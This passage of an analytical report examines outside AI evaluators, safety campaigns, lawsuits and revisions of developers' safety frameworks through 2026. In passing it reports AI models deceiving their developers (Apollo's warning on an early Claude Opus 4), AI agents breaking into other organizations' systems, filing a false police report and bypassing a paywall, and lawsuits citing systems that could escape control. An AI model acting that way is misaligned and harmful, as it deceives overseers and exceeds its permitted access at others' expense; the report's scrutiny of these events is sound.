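The effect on other employees does not depend on who is right. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that were normal a week earlier. If that is true, an evaluator could keep all its formal rights at OpenAI and still learn less, because employees who are unsure of the rules will say as little as possible. Developers could reduce this risk by writing down what staff may tell an evaluator and letting them ask for a ruling beforehand.

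Companies have good reason to worry about where their secrets go, because an evaluator that holds the secrets of several developers is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterward.

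### Whether outside testing changes releases

Outside testers have helped fix safeguards, but there is little evidence that they have stopped a release. In one of the best-known attempts, Apollo Research, a British evaluator that looks for signs that models deceive their users or developers, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It advised the company not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic released a later version and said that it had largely fixed the problem. Anthropic included Apollo's warning in its published account of the model, which is another example of candor within a cooperative relationship. It is unclear whether the warning changed the outcome, since Anthropic was still training the model and had found related problems itself.

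Government institutes have had more specific successes. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. Together they could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and some of these led to engineering changes.

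Flaws of this kind suit outside testers because the tester can demonstrate the attack, the company can confirm it, and a repair rarely delays a product for long. A warning that a model might be misaligned is much harder to prove, and acting on it could delay the company by months.

The longest delays on record followed developers' own tests or accidents. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal evaluations found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity (X-Risk Daily, *X-Risk Weekly*, 2026). On August 18 it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, and it also delayed a release, citing a safety review (X-Risk Daily). METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in came out on August 26, so its publication can't have caused these decisions, although OpenAI may already have known what METR was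 finding. Amodei lists the delay of Mythos among the costly steps Anthropic has taken for safety, but he presents it as the company's own choice.

The UK institute's tests of Mythos 5 may be a partial exception. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing one stage of training to improve safety after the summer's incidents. The institute had discovered one of those incidents, and when Anthropic announced its changes, it discussed that incident alongside the three it had found itself. The institute's report probably added to the pressure, but Anthropic already had reason to act before the report appeared.

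An outside test might also lead a company to hold back a model without the public learning of it. Developers have little reason to say that an evaluator persuaded them not to release a model, and confidentiality terms may stop the evaluator from saying so. Public cases therefore give a minimum for how often testing makes a difference. They are also a biased sample, because companies are more willing to publicize a flaw they fixed quickly than a warning they ignored.

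In a progress report for its funders, METR argued that evaluators could have more influence if they examined companies at regular intervals instead of rushing to test each model before its launch (METR (2026)). Its Frontier Risk Report covered the AI agents that companies were using internally, and deeper access let METR state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. Regular assessments can also catch dangers that arise before a company releases a model. However, they are not tied to a launch date that a bad result could postpone.

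### How independent the evaluators are

An evaluator that criticizes a developer too harshly can lose the access it needs for its next review. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) flatly answers no, partly for this reason. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't remove its supervisors, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

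Gyges also objects to METR's size. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The team of six would be about a sixth of METR's staff, so METR could not do the same at many other developers without growing. It has the money to grow, having raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its August 2026 funding update.

Personal ties are harder to fix. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a company would have to withdraw from auditing it. The comparison favors METR in one respect, because auditors collect fees from the companies they check and METR refuses such fees.

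Gyges thinks the free tokens undermine that refusal, since they could be worth millions of dollars. METR has $71 million in commitments, so it could probably buy its own tokens. But only a model's developer can give METR access before release, and this gives developers much more power over METR than the tokens do. Anthropic's own standard is that an evaluator should own no Anthropic shares and should not depend on the company financially or operationally. METR's staff currently use Anthropic's desks, hardware and tokens, so METR does not fully meet the operational part.

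Some of METR's funding is also linked to Anthropic. Gyges traces the links through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. It funded the organization from which METR later separated, and several prominent METR employees used to work there. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR seems to have mostly stopped taking money directly from Coefficient Giving, but it received $10 million from a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but admits to having no proof.

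Nothing suggests that a funder has asked METR to be lenient with Anthropic, and the October review is evidence against it. But shared funding can affect an evaluator even if funders give no instructions. People who rely on the same few donors tend to agree about which risks matter and which companies are trustworthy, and an evaluator with those views may not think to investigate what an outsider would.

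People move between evaluators and developers too. In 2025, Korbak was at the UK institute and Balesni was at Apollo Research, and both later worked at OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise and can bring developers staff who understand what evaluators need. But they also give evaluators' employees a reason to stay on good terms with companies that might later hire them for much higher pay. Requiring evaluators' staff to wait before joining a company they had reviewed would reduce this incentive, but it might make hiring harder for small nonprofits.

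Cotra's answer to doubts about independence is to publish evidence so that other scientists can judge an evaluator's work. This would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. METR has partly done this, describing its methods in an appendix to its report on the Hugging Face break-in but not sharing its prompts or code. The approach works only as far as the developer allows, and it would have been little help to readers of the November assessment.

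Using several evaluators may also help. Anthropic is working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specializes in biological risks, and is talking to others, including Hugging Face. If two evaluators examine the same question and disagree, readers learn that the answer is uncertain. But a developer with several evaluators can give the best access to the most lenient one. In the bidding model, companies offered more because they were competing for a single respected partner. Here the evaluators compete for access to a few companies, which puts the companies in the stronger position.

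Developers could easily give up some of their power over evaluators. In METR's trial with four companies, any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. If a developer had to announce that it was ending an evaluator's access, and the evaluator could then give its own account of why, retaliating for a harsh review would at least embarrass the developer.

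## How safety groups put pressure on AI developers, and what has come of it

Unlike evaluators such as METR, campaigners don't need a developer's permission to do their work. They can threaten a developer's reputation, sales, share price, legal position or ability to keep staff. They have done best with narrow demands, especially when someone else had the power to delay the company's plans. Some chief executives have responded sympathetically to calls to stop building more powerful models, but no developer has agreed to the indefinite halt that many protesters want.

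### Exposing broken promises

In 2025, critics of Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for a timely safety report that named the outside testers, a request Google could easily meet. After its June protest, PauseAI organized an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the promise it had made in Seoul. Google published safety documents when it released Gemini 3 Pro that November, and named several outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

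This was close to what PauseAI had requested, but its campaign deserves only part of the credit. By then Google had signed a European Union code of practice that calls for safety reports on new models, and California had passed a law requiring large developers to publish one at release. Google would probably have started reporting more promptly even without the protests.

The Midas Project, a small American watchdog, specializes in checking whether AI developers keep their promises. In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI said it would publish a final safety framework within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May that xAI had missed the deadline, and journalists reported this. xAI published the framework in August, but the criticism may have had little to do with it. A company that felt much pressure could have acted sooner, and a few weeks before publishing, xAI had agreed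 to follow the safety chapter of the European code, which requires a framework.

Under new laws, this kind of exposure can now lead to fines as well as embarrassment. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The risk of being fined over a framework's wording also gives developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

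The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, grades developers instead of challenging them over individual broken promises. A panel of independent experts assigns the grades, which the institute publishes in its AI Safety Index.

| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
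| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

All five grades rose over the year, but the institute also changed its indicators between editions, so companies may have improved less than their grades did. A developer can raise its grade by publishing more documents, which has some value but is very different from reducing risk. In both 2025 editions, no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI at least as capable as humans.

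Grading has one advantage over ordinary criticism, because it lets safety groups praise careful companies as well as expose careless ones, which gives a company near the top a reason to stay there.

### Boycotts

Customers can leave a chatbot within minutes, so a boycott of one is easier to join than a boycott of a lumber retailer. The largest so far, QuitGPT, grew rapidly in late February 2026 after OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. The government had just cut off Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from one day to the next. Within days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic and added contract language against domestic surveillance.

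The speed of that response is fairly good evidence that the backlash mattered. It is less clear how much of the pressure came from customers, because employees of OpenAI and Google had also protested publicly. The organizers counted about 1.5 million people as having joined the boycott by early March, though some may only have shared a message. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, so even 1.5 million departures would have been less than 0.2% of the total. OpenAI may have worried more about its reputation, or about losing staff, than about lost subscriptions.

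The boycott concerned surveillance and weapons rather than the risk of losing control of AI. Many people who left ChatGPT switched to Anthropic's Claude, which briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. This kind of boycott can reward one developer for being more careful than another, but it gives developers no reason to slow down together, since the favored company gains customers by continuing to compete.

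### Employees and the September slowdown

AI researchers are hard to replace and can easily find work elsewhere, so developers have a strong reason to keep them happy. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticize the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed, and within about a week OpenAI was telling former employees it would not enforce the agreements. The episode is some of the best evidence that exposure can change a developer's conduct. The demand was specific, OpenAI had shown no sign of dropping the agreements before the report, and its current staff had an obvious interest in the outcome.

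A much larger change followed a resignation in September 2026. Huamani and Chan (2026) recount in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that an Anthropic researcher quit with a dire warning about AI's danger to humanity, and that days later Amodei, Altman, Musk and other industry leaders said AI development needed to slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12.

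The resignation may have affected the timing, but it came after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems. Developers also had commercial reasons to welcome a slowdown, since a company spending heavily to keep up with its rivals could benefit from an agreement that let them all spend less. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), which EconoTimes republished from *The Conversation*, asked whether the proposal was a safety measure or a strategic retreat.

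The September statements were promises, most of which depended on what other companies did. Mills (2026), in *Slowing AI Development Backed by OpenAI After 2026 Breach*, described Altman as open to slowing down voluntarily together with other leading developers. Anthropic's decision to let evaluators work inside the company was a firmer commitment because it didn't depend on other companies.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also planning an industry body to set safety standards, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed modeling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry supervises brokers. Such a body could make it easier for each developer to be careful, as the Equator Principles did for banks. It could also resemble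 the timber industry's Sustainable Forestry Initiative, whose members wrote their own rules. Much will depend on whether outsiders help write the standards and whether the body can penalize its members.

### Marches and hunger strikes

Street protests mainly threaten a developer's reputation, and perhaps its ability to keep employees who have to walk past them. On July 11, 2026, hundreds of people marched in San Francisco from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, carrying banners that read "Stop the AI Race" and "Pause AI" (Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*). Two months later the companies' leaders endorsed a slowdown, but the break-ins are a much more likely reason than the march.

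The October protest was smaller in San Francisco but covered far more of the country. On October 20, activists in 50 cities and on college campuses joined a walkout organized by Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and labor unions had launched in August. Only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). They wanted a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules. Some of their signs were about data centers' use of water, which suggests that the movement can recruit people who care little about losing control of AI. Including such concerns may also make the movement's demands less clear. In the research on shareholder proposals, unclear demands led companies to concede less.

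AI researchers and local residents protested at Anthropic's headquarters on November 19, the day its shares began trading (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). Police arrested some of the protesters. Choosing that day was a good way to get investors' attention, but the protest doesn't seem to have frightened them. The shares closed up 17%, according to the Associated Press. They might have risen slightly more without the protest, but no one could detect so small an effect on a first day of trading.

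Four days later, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside the same building. His main demand was that Anthropic stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) lists other demands, including that the company spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Callender promised to end the strike if any one of eight conditions was met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). The easiest for Anthropic to meet was probably adding a message titled "AI might kill everyone" to its products.

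Callender said a strike of more than 40 days would be "bad press for Anthropic," and planned to target OpenAI next (Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*). The threat was weak in two ways. Callender had promised to stop if certain health limits were passed, so the company could expect the strike to end even if it conceded nothing. Giving in might also encourage more hunger strikes. Anthropic did not immediately answer Davis's request for comment. The strike entered its tenth day on December 2.

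Earlier hunger strikes had ended without a halt to development. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic, and a simultaneous strike outside Google DeepMind in London ended sooner. Michaël Trazzi, one of the London strikers, had asked only that Hassabis say publicly that DeepMind would stop if every other major developer did. In January 2026 an interviewer in Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause on those terms, and he said he thought so. The strike may have helped prompt the question, but Hassabis already favored international coordination, and his answer committed him to very little.

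Few campaigners are willing to go this far. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) noticed that the movement is less open to drastic measures than its apocalyptic warnings would suggest. That restraint may be sensible, since the experiments on radical tactics found that these tactics lost radicals more support than they won for moderates.

### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

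Campaigners won their most detailed concessions in a dispute over who controls OpenAI. The company began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a business that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it announced a plan for the nonprofit to keep a large shareholding but give up control. Critics feared that nobody would then be able to put safety ahead of profit.

Musk, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, had already asked a federal court to block the restructuring. Law360 lists briefs in the case from Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation, and from Kathleen Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware. In March 2025, the judge refused to stop the restructuring before a trial.

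Other campaigners focused on Jennings and her counterpart in California, Rob Bonta. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and state attorneys general are responsible for protecting charities' assets. A coalition of California nonprofits petitioned Bonta, and in April 2025 former OpenAI employees joined academics and nonprofit leaders in an open letter, *Not for Private Gain*, urging both officials to intervene. On May 5, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision it said it made after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

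The restructuring went ahead in October 2025 after the attorneys general had negotiated conditions:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety committee can require changes to a model and can halt its release.
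- The committee's chair may observe meetings of the company's board but does not sit on it.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

These are binding policies, the second rung of the ladder, and go well beyond what protests or scorecards have obtained. But campaigners lost on other points. OpenAI removed the cap on investors' profits, the foundation kept only about 26% of the company's shares, and most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The power to halt a release will reduce risk only if those directors are willing to use it.

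There is strong evidence that the attorneys general caused the change, because OpenAI gave up a plan it had publicly defended and named them when it did so. They could have gone to court, and a delay could have cost OpenAI billions of dollars, since its investor SoftBank was entitled to cut its investment by that much if the company failed to restructure by the end of 2025. It is harder to judge how much credit the campaigners deserve. Jennings was already reviewing the plan before the April letter, but the campaigners gave both offices legal arguments, the support of former insiders, and reason to think that the public would notice if they did nothing.

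### The lawsuit to freeze frontier AI

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new frontier models. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Public Citizen's announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks in its headline.

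The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs list five:

1. recursive self-improvement
2. developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
3. deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers
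5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also call this conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for unreasonable interference with the public's health, safety or comfort. Pollution and factory noise are traditional examples.

Most of the nonprofits' evidence of danger comes from the defendants. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly," along with warnings from Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind. The nonprofits tell the court that the companies "are not wrong." They also list recent incidents in which AI agents allegedly got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall around Georgia's vote-count data.

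One obstacle is that the nonprofits must show they have the right to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled that an organization can meet this requirement if it spent resources responding to the practice it is challenging. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs claim they had to divert resources from other planned work, and the ruling is probably why they make that claim.

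A harder problem is that the greatest harm has not happened yet. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported lawyers' doubts about such cases before the nonprofits filed theirs. The hacking incidents give a judge something concrete to rule on, but they better support an order to prevent hacking than an order to stop building models. A judge may also think legislators should make such a large decision. The companies could argue, as Home Depot did about old-growth wood, that if only the named defendants had to stop, their customers would go to competitors.

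By the day after the filing, no defendant had responded in court and no judge had ruled. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately reply to requests, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Even a failed suit could help campaigners if it first reaches discovery, when each side must hand over internal documents.

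### Lawsuits by the states

State officials have made similar demands with a better chance of success. On September 28, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to bar OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*). The request is part of a lawsuit Florida filed in June, accusing OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children. The judge had not ruled on the request by mid-November.

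After Florida's request, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. Bot Mutiny's summary places the pause after the request, but *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* (Downing, 2026) reported that OpenAI said it had stopped the week before. The request therefore can't have caused the pause, unless OpenAI knew it was coming. Nor, with the same exception, can it have caused OpenAI's decision to scrap a new model, which *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) reported alongside the request. News that OpenAI's agents had tried to break into several more organizations appeared on September 23, at about the time of the pause, and is a more likely influence. The June lawsuit may have contributed too.

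Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they filed separately but shared lawyers and large parts of the text. They mainly allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They also want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Attaching that demand to a consumer protection case is shrewd, because the states can point to people who have already been hurt. However, a court could compensate those people without restricting self-improving AI.

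### What a public listing adds

A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about serious risks to its business. In its filings before it went public in November, Anthropic disclosed that its technology had passed a threshold calling for precautions against recursive self-improvement. METR had thought it plausible that the models had crossed such a threshold by July, but Anthropic's statement was in a securities filing, and investors can sue a company whose filings mislead them. Anthropic also told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the insurance industry could cover. The nonprofits quoted this warning in their lawsuit two days later.

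Shareholders can also file resolutions, as they did at Home Depot. Under rules the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2020, an investor can file after holding $25,000 of shares for one year, $15,000 for two or $2,000 for three. An activist who bought $25,000 of Anthropic shares on November 19 would have to wait until November 2027, and one with $2,000 until November 2029. That is a long time in AI, so in the meantime campaigners would do better to persuade large investors to raise safety with management privately.

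Even then, shareholder votes may have little force. Google's founders hold about half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority at Meta, so other shareholders can embarrass these companies but not outvote their leaders. Anthropic created a trust to choose a majority of its directors, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company. This should make it harder for investors to force out directors who put safety first, but it would also protect directors from investors who want the company to do more about safety.

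A stock market listing also gives a developer new reasons to hurry, because shareholders expect growth. OpenAI has postponed its listing while it works on safety, according to Huamani and Chan. The delay may ease that pressure, but it also postpones the disclosure duties and shareholder votes that campaigners could use.

### How developers and their allies fight back

OpenAI used the courts against some of its critics during the fight over its restructuring. In counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) said that his actions had "taken a toll" and threatened its relationships with investors, partners and employees. Campaigners could take this as evidence that attacks on a developer hurt it, though a company seeking a court order has good reason to emphasize the damage.

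OpenAI then used the Musk case to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. It said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, denied that Musk was behind the group. He said a sheriff's deputy had served him at home with a subpoena that covered private messages about a California AI bill. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said the dispute had made it hard for his group to buy insurance. A group with a handful of staff may have to stop its other work to answer a demand that a company with thousands of employees could handle easily.

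The subpoenas also drew public criticism from Joshua Achiam, one of OpenAI's senior staff. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, another group that received one, now supplies a lawyer for the nonprofits' suit against the five developers, so the subpoenas evidently did not frighten off everyone.

Industry figures have also spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments, to oppose candidates who favor strict AI laws. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group. Because developers are divided, campaigners can sometimes find an ally among them.

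Developers can also face legal trouble for agreeing with their critics. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that within about a week of the September statements, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026) describes the claim as an antitrust case. Brazilian soy traders faced the same accusation over the Amazon pact. Developers risk a suit from safety groups if they keep competing at full speed and a suit for collusion if they coordinate with rivals. A government could remove the risk of a collusion suit by authorizing the agreement.

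### Whether pressure makes developers less open

If campaigners use developers' own warnings against them, developers may stop giving warnings. Florida relied on OpenAI's statements in September, and the nonprofits relied on statements from all five developers in November. After Anthropic disclosed that it had passed the self-improvement threshold, prominent supporters of faster AI development also criticized it, according to Davis, in a published statement accusing it of being disingenuous about safety.

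A simple model shows when lawsuits would lead a developer to keep quiet. Suppose that publishing a warning is expected to cost it L in court. If it hides the warning, the information comes out anyway with probability q, and the developer then pays L plus a penalty P for having hidden it. A developer that cares only about money publishes if

L < q(L + P),

or equivalently if q is more than L/(L + P). With L at $10 million and P at $30 million, it publishes if the chance of discovery is above 25%. If lawsuits raise L to $30 million, it publishes only if that chance is above 50%. Raising P to $90 million would bring the figure back to 25%.

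Campaigners can therefore protect openness by punishing concealment much more severely than bad news. Securities law already does this to some extent, which may be why Anthropic put such stark warnings in its November filings even though Florida had just used OpenAI's warnings in court. So far there is no clear sign that lawsuits or protests have made developers publish less, and Anthropic's stated reasons for removing evidence from METR's reports were unrelated to either. But the most likely losses would be hard to notice, such as a frank internal memo that an employee decides not to write because a court might read it.

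### The case for patience

Organizers argue that people shouldn't judge a protest by what a company does in the following month. Irreplaceable told KQED that it wanted to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and bring about federal legislation. On this view, campaigners win by making an unthinkable demand respectable, so that politicians can support it when an accident or an election creates an opportunity.

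The past few years fit this account fairly well. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no leading developer paused. By September 2026, the heads of the biggest developers were themselves calling for a slowdown. Democrats who stress the need to regulate AI won control of Congress in November, and Public Citizen tells its supporters that "huge majorities" want AI stopped.

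But the technology changed at least as much as the politics did. Models became far more capable and began breaking into real organizations, which would have alarmed the public and the companies even without protests. Campaigners may still have mattered because they were already calling for a pause when the break-ins happened, so people who knew of the idea could treat the break-ins as a reason for one rather than as an ordinary security problem.

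Public opinion would be a better place to look for this effect than company announcements. The October walkout took place in 50 cities two weeks before the midterm elections, so researchers could compare how views of AI changed in those cities and in similar ones without a rally. The German studies of Fridays for Future used this kind of comparison and found that the Greens gained support, but those protests were far larger than a protest of two dozen people outside an office.

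## How voluntary safety promises are kept, dropped or made law

Evaluators and campaigners both hold developers to documents the developers wrote. METR tests the claims in Anthropic's risk reports, and the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. Safety frameworks began in 2023 as voluntary policies. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers for breaking their frameworks, but the developers still decide most of what they promise in them.

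### The first frameworks and the Seoul deadline

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea. The policy relied on if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped for a "race to the top," in which competitors would copy the policy and governments might eventually write it into law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

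Governments then gave the rest of the industry a deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set in advance. A few more companies signed later. Only twelve have published frameworks, so several signatories have not kept even the part of the pledge that is easiest to check.

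### Scoring the promises

The fullest attempt to check whether companies kept a pledge covers the earlier White House commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies (the original fifteen plus Apple, which joined in 2024) using evidence each company had itself published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

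Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the other five averaged about 50%. Some of the eleven barely develop models, and any company has good reason not to publish the details of its security. The scores therefore measure what a company can show in public, which may be less than it does. They also don't measure whether the pledge changed anything.

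In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied its competitors' best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall is a matter of choice.

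Most of the frameworks explained fairly well how the company decides whether to release a model. But all twelve scored zero on another criterion because none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Such a promise would have ruled out the veto that Anthropic held over METR's October review.

On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest-scoring company was outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may find it easier to publish promises when they face less pressure to carry them out. A company that is years from building a dangerous model gives up little by promising to stop if it builds one.

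### Changes that companies did not announce

A company can also weaken a framework after receiving credit for it. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. The version it published in August, after the Midas Project had complained about the delay, promised less on this point, saying only that xAI "may" show outside testers unredacted versions of its publications.

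Google DeepMind's framework once had a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. A 2025 revision replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates," which is much harder to check. Stelling and colleagues also found that the new version allowed the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it added little risk beyond what competitors' models already posed.

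Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how common such changes are. The study covers twelve revisions by seven companies. For each change that altered what a company had committed to, it asks whether someone who read only the company's own summary of the revision would learn about it. If M is the number of these changes, S the number that the summary left out and P the number that it mentioned only vaguely, then the share that readers could not properly identify is

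(S + P) / M = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%.

Counting only the changes that the summaries left out completely, the share is 30%. These figures exclude xAI, which published no summaries.

When companies changed an existing commitment, they weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document 75% of the time. They also added 173 new commitments, and counting these as changes lowers the share to about 48%. Frameworks are therefore not simply shrinking, although a new promise may be worth less than an old one. Summaries did not identify 70% of the weakened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones. These omissions may not be deliberate, since the writers may just be keener to describe what they added.

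Zhu used AI models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, and no second person coded the documents independently. The models' coding differed from Zhu's mainly on which changes a summary had mentioned clearly enough, so the 64% figure is less certain than the finding that most revised commitments became weaker.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The most disputed revision came in February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. The new version no longer described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

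Anthropic gave three main reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly. And some protections the most capable models would need, such as security against the best-equipped spy agencies, might be impossible for one company to achieve.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe two further arguments. The first is that if Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies could take the lead. The second is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have been burdensome.

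Anthropic replaced its promise to act with a promise to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and it kept its existing safeguards. METR's 2026 reviews of the risk reports were therefore partly a result of the revision that critics disliked most.

Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the old policy had already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them, and they blame the company for letting people believe the commitment was firmer. They first reacted negatively to the change but came to think that admitting a limit was better than leaving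 in place a promise the company would not honor. They still worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse.

Anthropic was honest about the main change, but the revision as a whole was not easy to follow. Zhu counted 86 changes, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment and 4 strengthened one. Anthropic's explanation did not mention 27 of the 86. The company has published a marked-up copy showing every edit for most of its other revisions, but not for this one. Anthropic's policy page lists four more revisions by July 2026, each with a marked-up copy.

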